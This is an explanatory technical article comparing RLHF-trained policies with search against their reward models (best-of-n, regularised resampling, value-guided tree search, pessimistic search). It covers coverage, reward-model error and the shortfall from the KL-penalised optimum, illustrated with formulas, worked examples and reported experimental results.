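# Divergence between RLHF-trained policies and their reward models in novel contexts

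## The policy, the reward model and two ways of optimising

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers collect human judgements on pairs of answers, fit a *reward model* to those judgements, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The language model is called the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever maps a situation to an action. Developers normally release the policy to users without the reward model.

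The policy's answers can therefore differ from those the reward model scores highest. An engineer who still had the reward model could take any prompt, generate a few hundred candidate answers, score them all and keep the best. The policy writes a single answer without using any scores. The two methods should give similar results on prompts that resemble the policy's training, but on unfamiliar prompts the policy's answer may score well below the best one found by search. Whether this happens systematically is an empirical question, and it is easy to confuse with whether the reward model's scores were any good in the first place.

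### From text predictor to policy

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), it outputs a probability for every possible next token, and pre-training adjusts its parameters until those probabilities fit an enormous corpus. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) describe an objective mismatch between capturing the statistics of text and doing what a user asks. Developers cannot simply train on the user's goal, because for many tasks nobody can write it down; the paper gives humour as an example.

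Supervised fine-tuning is the first remedy. People supply examples of good answers and the model learns to imitate them, so nobody has to say what makes them good. RLHF usually comes after this step and tries to recover the objective behind people's judgements. As Chaudhari and colleagues point out, this assumes that a numerical reward can represent the objective and that a neural network can approximate that reward.

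The raw material is comparisons. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. To turn those picks into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking from paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, it gives the probability that a person picks $y_1$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

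Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. A one-point lead corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to maximise the probability of the annotators' choices.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding five points to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the predictions unchanged, so a 4 on a tax question and a 4 on a poem may not mean the same thing. Any comparison of the policy with search therefore has to hold the prompt fixed. The *reward gap* is the score of the search's answers minus the score of the policy's answers, on the same prompt and under the same reward model.

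Chaudhari and colleagues also interpret the fitting step in Bayesian terms. The comparisons are the evidence, the Bradley–Terry formula is the likelihood, and the fitted reward model is the single most probable hypothesis about what people value. Many other hypotheses would fit the same comparisons nearly as well, but they can assign very different values to answers that no annotator saw. They warn that with limited feedback and a flexible network, the reward model will give inaccurate values to unfamiliar inputs.

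Then comes the reinforcement learning. The policy answers a prompt from a training set $D$, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm (traditionally proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this process can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the *reference model*, the model from which RL training starts, usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. The charge is proportional to the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

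$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts weight on answers that the reference model would rarely produce. With a coefficient $\beta$ setting the price, the whole objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

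People disagree about what the penalty is for. Robert Kirk, a doctoral student in reinforcement learning at University College London, has called it "an optimisation hack" that keeps training stable. On the rival view, the penalty is part of the goal. The ideal policy is then a distribution over answers weighted towards high scores, and a policy that always gives the top-scoring answer has collapsed. Kirk accepts that the question may be empirical. Either way, even a perfectly trained policy on a perfectly familiar prompt will score below an exhaustive search, because training penalised it for moving away from the reference model. A positive reward gap on unfamiliar prompts is therefore evidence of a problem there only if it is larger than the gap on familiar ones.

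The $x\sim D$ in the objective means that the average runs only over training prompts. Chaudhari and colleagues observe that a deployed model can be given any conceivable prompt, so the policy must generalise very well. When a user types something unlike anything in $D$, the objective included no term for it, and no reward model is used during deployment to penalise a bad answer.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

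In *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization*, Beren (2022) borrowed a distinction from Bayesian statistics that fits this situation well. A later version, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, appeared as part of the work of Conjecture, an AI safety company.

*Direct optimisation* finds a good answer for the case at hand by searching for candidates and scoring them at that moment. The post's standard example is Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method from game-playing programs. For each move, the program builds a new tree of possible moves and replies, evaluates where they lead, and picks the move that scores best. With more computing time, it can search deeper. *Amortised optimisation* does the search during training, so that a learned mapping gives the answer at once. The name comes from accounting, because a large amount of computation done up front is spread over many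 later uses that each need little.

In chess, a direct optimiser such as a tree-search program needs the rules and a lot of computation. An amortised player has to learn from millions of games, after which it maps a position to a move in a single pass through a network. In a bizarre position, the tree-search program can still work forward from the position itself, but the amortised player has to extend patterns it learned from other positions, so its move is only as good as its generalisation. According to the Conjecture post, with unlimited computing power a direct optimiser would find the true optimum, while an amortised one would converge on the best possible summary of its training data.

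One commenter under the post objected to that last step because, in reinforcement learning, extra computation is mostly used to gather more experience, so the data doesn't stay fixed while the model fits it better. With enough exploration, the training data would come to include the same solutions that a direct optimiser finds. The objection is fair, and it is relevant to RLHF because a developer who adds more kinds of prompt to $D$ makes fewer contexts unfamiliar. It doesn't apply to the prompts that are still missing.

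Applied to a reward model, the two approaches look like this. The notation adapts another commenter's, which is simpler than the post's own, and it leaves out the KL penalty:

$$\text{direct:}\quad y^*(x) = \underset{y\in A}{\mathrm{argmax}}\; r(x,y)$$

$$\text{amortised:}\quad \hat\phi = \underset{\phi}{\mathrm{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big], \quad\text{then draw } y\sim\pi_{\hat\phi}(\cdot\mid x)$$

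$A$ is the set of candidates that the budget allows. The maximisation in the first line happens after the user's prompt arrives. The second line maximises an average over training prompts with respect to the parameters $\phi$, and this finishes before the user's prompt arrives.

Kirk drew this mapping in a comment under the Conjecture post. His direct optimiser is rejection sampling, more often called *best-of-n*, which draws $n$ answers from a model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. It needs no training beyond that of the reward model but uses far more compute per answer. His amortised optimiser is the RLHF policy, which uses compute for optimisation during training and then answers with a single generation. He sets the KL penalty aside to make the comparison exact.

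He also notes that RLHF doesn't match the post's description of amortisation as supervised learning from a stock of solved problems, because RLHF has no such stock. One could create a stock by collecting best-of-n winners, then fine-tune a model to imitate them. The mismatch looks less serious given the wider technical literature. Amos (2022), a tutorial on amortised optimisation, includes methods from control and reinforcement learning that train a model on the objective itself, with no stored solutions to copy. RLHF fits that description. Amos treats all these methods as learning to predict the solutions to problems that recur in similar forms, which can speed up solving them by many orders of magnitude.

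The mapping is only approximate, because a system can combine both ways of optimising. AlphaGo, the Go program that the Conjecture post cites, starts its search from moves that a trained network proposes, and uses a second estimate to avoid playing every line to the end. Best-of-n is a similar hybrid because a trained model writes the candidates, so scoring cannot find a good answer to a strange prompt if the model never produces one. The policy may do some searching too. A footnote to the post describes step-by-step reasoning in a language model's output as a basic form of planning, and commenters disputed how much search could happen inside the network. But an RLHF policy working alone does not consult the reward model, even if it deliberates before answering.

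The chess analogy also fails in one important respect. The rules of chess are exact in every position, but a reward model is a learned approximation, and some inputs are unlike its own training data. Best-of-n re-optimises for each new prompt, but the score it optimises may be wrong for that prompt.

Kirk ends his comment by asking how well the RLHF policy generalises compared with the reward model and best-of-n. He wanted to study this with an experiment like those on *over-optimisation*, which is pushing the reward model's score up past the point where true quality starts to fall. He noted that this would be hard, because if answers get worse on new prompts, the cause might be over-optimisation or a failure to generalise. Separating the two cleanly would take a "gold" reward model that is itself reliable on the new prompts.

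### Three gaps

Suppose a user writes to an assistant, "My dog died this morning. How do I cancel his insurance?" The reward model was trained on comparisons of answers to ordinary how-to questions, where annotators tended to pick long, well-organised answers. Best-of-n selects a 600-word guide with headings and a section on choosing the next insurance policy. The RLHF policy writes one sentence of condolence and the two steps that matter. The hypothetical numbers below show people's preferences on the same scale as the reward model's scores.

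| | Reward model's score | People's rating | Score minus rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search's answer (long guide) | 3.1 | 1.5 | +1.6 |
| Policy's answer (short reply) | 1.9 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Difference | 1.2 | −0.9 | 2.1 |

The first column compares the policy with the reward model. The reward model scores the long guide 1.2 points above the short reply, which by the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people would pick the guide about 77% of the time. The middle column compares the policy with people, who pick the guide only 29% of the time, so the policy is right where it differs from its reward model. The last column compares the reward model with people and shows that it scores the guide too high and the short reply too low.

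In these columns, the amount people would gain from the search's answer equals the reward gap minus the difference in the reward model's errors, here 1.2 − 2.1 = −0.9. A reward gap is bad for users only when it exceeds that difference. The errors aren't random, because picking the top scorer from a large batch tends to favour answers that the reward model over-scores.

A policy could do better than the reward model that trained it because it also learned from other sources. Pre-training exposed it to a great deal of writing about grief, supervised fine-tuning gave it examples of good answers, and the KL penalty kept it from drifting far from either. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a paper on why reinforcement learning helps fine-tuning, notes that passing human preferences through a reward model can only lose information about them. What the policy learned elsewhere avoided this loss because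 it never passed through the reward model.

If the policy instead answered with tips on caring for an elderly dog, the reward model and the owner would both give it a low score, and the reward gap would reflect a real failure. If the policy wrote the 600-word guide itself, the reward gap would disappear, but the owner would be no happier. The reward gap alone therefore can't show whether a policy serves people well. To find out, researchers need an *independent judge*, meaning a person or separate model that rates answers and played no part in training the policy. Chaudhari and colleagues note that the people who evaluate a model may differ from those whose comparisons trained the reward model, and may want different things.

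### What makes a context novel

A *novel context* is a kind of prompt or task that was rare or absent in RL training. The mildest kind is a new topic in a familiar format, such as a question about beekeeping for a policy trained on prompts about cookery and travel. A new task format is a bigger change. For example, a policy trained to write summaries may be asked for a legal contract, which needs a different length and tone and where errors have different consequences.

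A context can be novel to the policy but not to the reward model, or the reverse, because developers can draw the RL prompts and the human comparisons from different places. If a topic was common in the comparisons but missing from RL training, the reward model may still score responses accurately, in which case a reward gap is informative. If the topic was missing from both, the scores are unreliable and even a large gap is hard to interpret.

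The largest shift comes when developers train a model mostly on chat and then use it as an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps by running commands, calling tools and reading the results. Chaudhari and colleagues set out the usual mathematical description of chat, in which the situation at each step is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and each new token extends the text in a fully predictable way. An agent's situation also depends on what a search engine or a file system returns. Kirk similarly argues that when a model is fine-tuned to query outside systems, the best policy has to respond to observations as well as produce the right distribution of text.

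Search is also harder to run on agent tasks. An engineer can score a hundred chat answers by running them through the reward model. To compare a hundred attempts at an agent's task, the engineer must either run each attempt to the end or rely on a reward model trained on finished chat replies to score incomplete work.

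## How search against a reward model works

An engineer measures a reward gap by comparing the policy with a search procedure. These procedures differ in their inputs, the compute they need, and sometimes the target they optimize, so the size of the gap depends partly on which one the engineer picks.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n samples $n$ independent responses to a prompt from a model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This takes $n$ generations and $n$ scorings, which can run in parallel, and doesn't require access to the sampled model's internal probabilities.

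Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, which makes it possible to calculate how far it moves from the sampled model. Give each possible answer a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's answers that score below it. The rank of a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of $n$ draws has a rank below $u$ only if all $n$ draws do, which happens with probability $u^n$, so the winner's rank has density $nu^{n-1}$. Its KL divergence from a single draw is then

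$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du \;=\; \log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

With natural logarithms, this is about 1.8 for $n=16$ and 5.9 for $n=1000$. Divergence grows slowly, even though the computation required grows in proportion to $n$.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As $n$ grows, best-of-n picks the better answer almost every time, and its divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, while the formula's value rises without limit. The formula is accurate when each answer is so improbable that $n$ draws almost never repeat one. Long, open-ended replies usually meet that condition, but yes-or-no answers don't.

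On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest-scoring of $n$ responses has an average rank of $n/(n+1)$ among the model's possible responses. Beirami and colleagues show that this is also the upper limit on how often best-of-$n$ can beat a single draw from the same model when the reward model is the judge. At $n=16$, the limit is 94%.

### The distribution that regularised search aims at

Best-of-n has no counterpart to the KL penalty in the RLHF objective, so it doesn't pursue quite the same goal. To find the ideal policy under the penalty, take a single prompt and put both parts of the objective inside one logarithm:

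$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;=\; -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because over all answers it adds up to some number $Z(x)$ rather than to 1. Dividing by $Z(x)$ fixes that and defines

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

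The objective then equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of states, as in an agent's task.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and $\beta=1$, then $\pi^*$ is exactly the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Without the penalty, the optimum would put all its probability on the top-scoring text, even if the reward model were perfect.

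Korbak and colleagues describe RL training and search as two ways of approximating the same posterior, $\pi^*$. Training adjusts a network's parameters to bring it close to $\pi^*$, which statisticians call variational inference. Search leaves the parameters unchanged and filters or reweights the network's samples. They argue that this view separates two kinds of failure: choosing a target that doesn't capture people's preferences, and approximating the chosen target badly. A reward gap can be evidence only about the second.

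The earlier example of the dead dog's insurance shows what $\beta$ does. The reward model scored the long guide 1.2 points above the short reply. Suppose the reference model writes the guide 1% of the time and the reply 5% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the score difference multiplies the odds of the guide relative to the reply by 3.3, but $\pi^*$ still produces the reply more often. With $\beta=0.25$, the multiplier is about 120, and the guide becomes 24 times as likely as the reply. Best-of-n with a large $n$ would return the guide, or something that scores higher, regardless of $\beta$.

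An engineer can't list every possible answer to compute $Z(x)$, but resampling makes this unnecessary. One way is to draw $n$ answers from the reference model and pick one at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. As $n$ grows, the pick's distribution approaches $\pi^*$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the procedure becomes best-of-n.

Another way is rejection sampling in the strict sense. The engineer draws an answer, accepts it with probability $\exp((r-R_{\max})/\beta)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, and otherwise draws again. Accepted answers follow $\pi^*$ exactly, but getting one can take many draws. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) put the number at about $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$ in general, for scores that run from 0 to $R_{\max}$. If $R_{\max}$ is 5, that is about 150 draws at $\beta=1$ and 22,000 at $\beta=0.5$.

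### Tree search with a value model

Best-of-n and resampling score an answer only once it is complete, so even if the third word ruins the answer, the model still writes the rest. Tree search intervenes earlier, but it needs an estimate of how promising an unfinished text is. An earlier paper, *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search* (2021), explains that the model's own probabilities are available at every word but don't reliably show how good the finished sentence will be, and that a quality score exists only for finished sentences. A *value model* provides the missing estimate by predicting the eventual score from a partial text.

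PPO, the usual RLHF training algorithm, already produces a value model as a by-product, and developers usually discard it. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept it and used it to guide Monte Carlo tree search, under the name PPO-MCTS. The inputs are a prompt, the trained policy, its value model and the reward function. To choose each token, the program runs $S$ simulations, each with four stages:

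1. *Select.* Start from the text so far and walk down the tree of possible continuations until reaching an unexplored one. At each branch, take the token $a$ that maximises
$$Q(s,a)+c\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s')}$$
where $s$ is the current text, $s'$ is that text with $a$ added, $Q$ is the estimated value of adding $a$, $N$ counts visits and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours tokens that the policy finds likely and the search has rarely tried.
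2. *Expand.* Add the policy's $k$ most probable next tokens as new branches.
3. *Evaluate.* Estimate the new text's worth with the value model, or use the actual reward if the text is finished.
4. *Back up.* Update the averages and visit counts on the path back to the start.

After $S$ simulations, the program chooses a token according to how often it visited each one, then repeats the process for the next token. Liu and colleagues estimate that this is $2S$ times slower than ordinary sampling, or about 100 times slower at their setting of $S=50$, before counting any time saved by reusing parts of the tree.

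The biggest gains came on a task where the model had to continue a negative prompt with positive text, or the reverse. One prompt began "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one". The plain policy's most likely next word was "bad", and the continuation stayed negative. Tree search looked a few steps ahead, chose "person" and produced a positive sentence. Across the test set, search raised the share of successful continuations from 52% to 87% for positive targets and from 65% to 91% for negative ones. Human raters also found the search's output closer to the desired sentiment, but they judged the plain policy's text to be on topic more often.

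On a second task, search reduced maximum toxicity by 34%. On a third, where the policy generated background knowledge for a question-answering system, search raised average accuracy only from 58.7% to 59.1%. The fourth task was the closest to ordinary RLHF, since the policy was a chatbot trained for helpfulness and harmlessness. Search raised its average reward from 1.72 to 1.75 and its win rate among human judges by 5 percentage points. The trained policy therefore fell well short of the reward that search could reach on the sentiment task, but only slightly short in chat.

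Liu and colleagues also tried judging partial texts with the reward model instead of the value model. In the chatbot task, this variant averaged 1.70, slightly below the policy with no search. Best-of-50 barely changed the sentiment results, but it ranked finished answers with the value model, so this result is weak evidence about standard best-of-n.

Two features of PPO-MCTS make it harder to use for measuring how much reward is available. Its estimates include PPO's KL penalty, so it searches for reward minus that penalty rather than reward alone. Its value model was also trained on the policy's own training episodes and has to generalise to unfamiliar prompts too, so a poor search result on such a prompt might come from errors in the value model rather than a lack of available reward.

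### What search cannot find, and what it finds too easily

All these procedures depend on the answers the sampled model generates. If it generates a particular excellent answer once in 1,000 samples on average, 100 samples have about a 10% chance of including it, and 1,000 samples have about a 63% chance.

The technical term for how well a model's samples include good answers is *coverage*. Huang and colleagues define it relative to a comparator $\mu$, meaning any policy whose quality one would like to match:

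$$C(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\mu(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is whichever model supplies the samples. $C$ is 1,000 if the comparator always gives the one-in-a-thousand answer, and 1 if it behaves just like the sampled model.

Rare answers are also where a reward model is most likely to be wrong. Suppose it is accurate except on one answer in a thousand, to which it gives an absurdly high score. A developer who checks a few dozen typical samples will probably miss the problem. But 1,000 samples have a 63% chance of including at least one such answer, by the same calculation as for the excellent answer, and best-of-1000 will then return a faulty one.

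Huang and colleagues turned this trade-off into a theorem. Let $q(x,y)$ be an answer's true quality, and let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's average squared error on answers from the sampled model. Once $n$ is large enough relative to coverage, the shortfall in true quality obeys

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[q]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[q]\;\lesssim\; R_{\max}\,\frac{C(x)\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon^2)}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

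where $\lesssim$ leaves out constant factors. The first term shrinks with $n$, because a bigger batch is more likely to contain something as good as the comparator's answers. The second grows with $n$, because best-of-n can make an answer up to $n$ times as likely as before, and so can magnify errors that were too rare to matter.

With the best choice of $n$, the upper bound on the shortfall scales as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. For small errors, this is worse than the $\varepsilon$ scaling that other methods can reach, and Huang and colleagues construct cases where best-of-n can do no better. They also prove that for any method that works by sampling and scoring, there is a case where the shortfall is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, however much computation the method uses. The best $n$ depends on both $C$ and $\varepsilon$. Engineers rarely know these values for a given prompt, let alone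 an unfamiliar one.

### Pessimistic search

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is to distrust high scores on answers that the model rarely gives. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with a $\chi^2$ penalty, which punishes large increases in an answer's probability more severely. The resulting ideal multiplies each answer's original probability by

$$\max\{0,\;(r(x,y)-\lambda)/\beta\}$$

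where $\lambda$ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's weight now grows in a straight line with its score, where the KL version's grows exponentially. The algorithm draws $n$ answers, estimates $\lambda$ from their scores, and then uses rejection sampling to return one answer. It needs on the order of $R_{\max}/\beta$ draws, up to a logarithmic factor. Where $R_{\max}/\beta$ is 10, that means tens of draws, against some 22,000 for the KL ideal. For a fixed $\beta$, extra draws cannot push quality below a guaranteed floor.

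The experiments were less clear-cut than the theory. Huang and colleagues compared the two methods using a small model, Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 draws per question, on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and the mathematics and chemistry parts of a general knowledge test (MMLU). On GSM8K with the weakest reward model, OASST, best-of-n ended 5.6% below the model's unaided accuracy and the pessimistic method 0.9% above it. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and the pessimistic method 12.4%. Many of the differences were within the margin of error, even though the pessimistic method used a tuned $\beta$ while best-of-n ran at one large $n$. Huang and colleagues suggest that right-or-wrong grading explains this, since their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-n is near-optimal under such grading.

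One of the paper's co-authors has since argued that the theory was too hard on best-of-n. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) point out that in open-ended tasks people only compare answers and never observe true quality as a number. Doubling every score doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks, but it does change the squared error. They therefore judge a method by its win rate, which is how often people (or some other ideal judge) would prefer its answer to one from the sampled model, and the reward model by how often it misorders two typical answers.

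By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier impossibility result depended on rare answers of very high quality. Missing such an answer can lower average quality a lot but hardly changes how often an answer wins.

This result supports best-of-n only when $n$ is tuned, because in the new bound the damage from reward-model errors still grows roughly in proportion to $n$. Sriraman and Block propose a simple fix: draw $N$ answers and return a random one from the top $N/M$, such as one of the top 20 when $N=1000$ and $M=50$. With $M$ fixed at 50, further draws improve the estimate of where the top 2% begins without pushing the choice further into the tail. They expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice where quality doesn't have to hold up as the number of draws grows.

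Their argument also affects how to report a reward gap. A gap in points depends on the reward model's scale, and one extreme score can dominate the average. The share of prompts on which the reward model scores the search's answer higher avoids both problems, but it doesn't show how large each difference is.

Neither paper tested the effect of unfamiliar prompts. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) did in *From Curiosity to Caution*, using a penalty on individual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers to GSM8K questions. The network's error is low on similar answers and high on unusual ones, so it serves as a measure of how unusual an answer is. The "caution" method subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and picks the answer with the highest result.

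Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated the answers, and OASST scored them. The penalty network was trained only on GSM8K, so MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (tasks outside mathematics) tested it on new material. Each cell below gives accuracy in percent at the best $n$, then at $n=512$.

| Test set | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
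| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On GSM8K the combination worked best and removed most of the decline. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model altogether worked better than using it. Yu and colleagues attribute this to spurious patterns in the reward model's scoring, such as higher scores for long, elaborate solutions. In one of their examples, the top-ranked answer out of 1,000 was wordy, wrong and missing the required answer format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. Some of the penalty's success may therefore come from favouring correctly formatted answers, which helps on these tests but might not carry over to open conversation.

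On BigBench-Hard, then, a policy could show a large reward gap while answering many more questions correctly than the search.

### Which model to sample from

The candidates can come from the reference model or from the trained policy, and the choice changes what the gap measures. Huang and colleagues' theory allows either, while Liu and colleagues searched from the trained policy.

Searching from the reference model compares direct and amortised optimisation from the same starting point, and lets researchers match the two by KL divergence using the best-of-n formula. But if training has moved the policy 10 units of KL divergence from the reference model, best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws to move as far. A search with a few hundred draws might well score below the policy, which would make the gap negative, but that wouldn't show that the policy's answer was the best available.

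Searching from the trained policy shows how much more reward it could get from answers it can already produce. This gap between the best score among several sampled answers and the policy's average score is almost always positive if the scores vary. If the scores on a prompt follow a bell curve, the best of 16 lies about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, on average. A policy whose scores vary twice as much on unfamiliar prompts will therefore show twice the gap there, even if its average score hasn't changed. A policy that gives nearly the same poor answer every time will show almost no gap. Researchers should therefore report the average and spread of the policy's scores along with the gap.

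Resampling from the trained policy also needs a correction. If the policy had already reached $\pi^*$, weighting its answers by $\exp(r/\beta)$ would count the reward twice and produce the ideal for half the intended $\beta$. To aim at $\pi^*$ itself, the weight has to be

$$w(x,y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

which requires both models' probabilities for each answer.

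With enough computing power, researchers can search from both the reference model and the policy on the same prompts. If search from the reference model finds high-scoring answers that search from the policy misses at the same $n$, RL training has probably made those answers too rare for the policy to produce.

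## What is lost when training replaces search

When training replaces search, a single network has to reproduce what search would have found on every prompt. An exact formula gives the amount lost on each prompt, so researchers can measure it without first knowing its causes.

### Measuring the shortfall

The derivation of the ideal policy $\pi^*$ put the KL-penalised objective in the form $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, so the most that any policy can achieve on a prompt is $\beta\log Z(x)$. A policy's *shortfall* is the distance between that maximum and its own result:

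$$\text{shortfall}(x)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the same identity for people's true reward. The algebra holds for any reward function, so it also applies to a reward model's scores. The shortfall then measures how far the policy is from maximising those scores, whether or not they match the true reward.

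Nobody can look up the probabilities of $\pi^*$, but substituting its definition gives a form that an engineer can estimate:

$$\text{shortfall}(x)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term needs scored samples from the reference model, and the second needs scored samples from the policy. The third needs both models' probabilities for the policy's samples.

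Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives them with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Then $Z$ is $0.70+0.25e^2+0.05e^4$, or about 5.28, and the maximum is $0.5\log 5.28$, or 0.83.

| Method | Probabilities of the three answers | Average reward | KL from reference | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.48 |
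| Best-of-4 | 0.24, 0.57, 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.00, 0.44, 0.56 | 1.56 | 1.58 | 0.06 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.00, 0.04, 0.96 | 1.96 | 2.78 | 0.26 |
| Ideal policy $\pi^*$ | 0.13, 0.35, 0.52 | 1.38 | 1.11 | 0 |

Best-of-64 earns far more reward than $\pi^*$ but has a larger shortfall than best-of-4, because it moves further from the reference model than the extra reward justifies. A perfectly trained policy would have no shortfall, because it would meet its training target, but it would still have a reward gap of 0.58 against best-of-64, which is the number of points search could add.

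The first term of the estimate is the hard one to measure. In the example, the third answer supplies 52% of $Z$ but makes up only 5% of the reference model's samples, so a batch of ten samples misses it 60% of the time. If the other two answers then appear in their usual proportions, the estimated maximum drops from 0.83 to 0.49, and a perfect policy appears to exceed the maximum by 0.34, which is impossible. Because the logarithm is concave, estimates of this term are also too low on average.

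The number of samples needed depends on the coverage $C$ defined by Huang and colleagues. With $\pi^*$ as the comparator, the relative variance of an estimate of $Z$ from $n$ samples is $(C-1)/n$. Here $C$ is 5.9, so reducing the relative standard error to 10% takes about 490 samples for a prompt with three possible answers. When high-reward answers have a one-in-a-million probability, it can take many millions of samples.

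Samples from the policy can help. With the resampling weight $w=(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi)\,e^{r/\beta}$, the average of $w$ over the policy's own answers is exactly $Z$, provided that the policy gives some probability to every answer the reference model can give. The shortfall then becomes

$$\beta\Big(\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log w]\Big)$$

This is zero only when every answer has the same weight. The estimate is precise when the policy is already close to $\pi^*$. But if the policy almost never gives some excellent answer, the sample will almost never include it, so the weights can look even when the true shortfall is large.

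### Flat rewards and weak gradients

The shortfall can persist because training barely moves the policy. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the gradient of the average reward on a prompt is

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\phi}[r]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\phi}\big[(r-\bar r)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score on that prompt. Each answer pushes the parameters in proportion to how far its score is from the average. If all the answers that the policy usually gives score about the same, the pushes are small and the policy hardly changes, even if a much better answer exists.

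*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a lower bound on training time. *Reward variance* is the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the average starting variance to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small as well as the gradient, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins.

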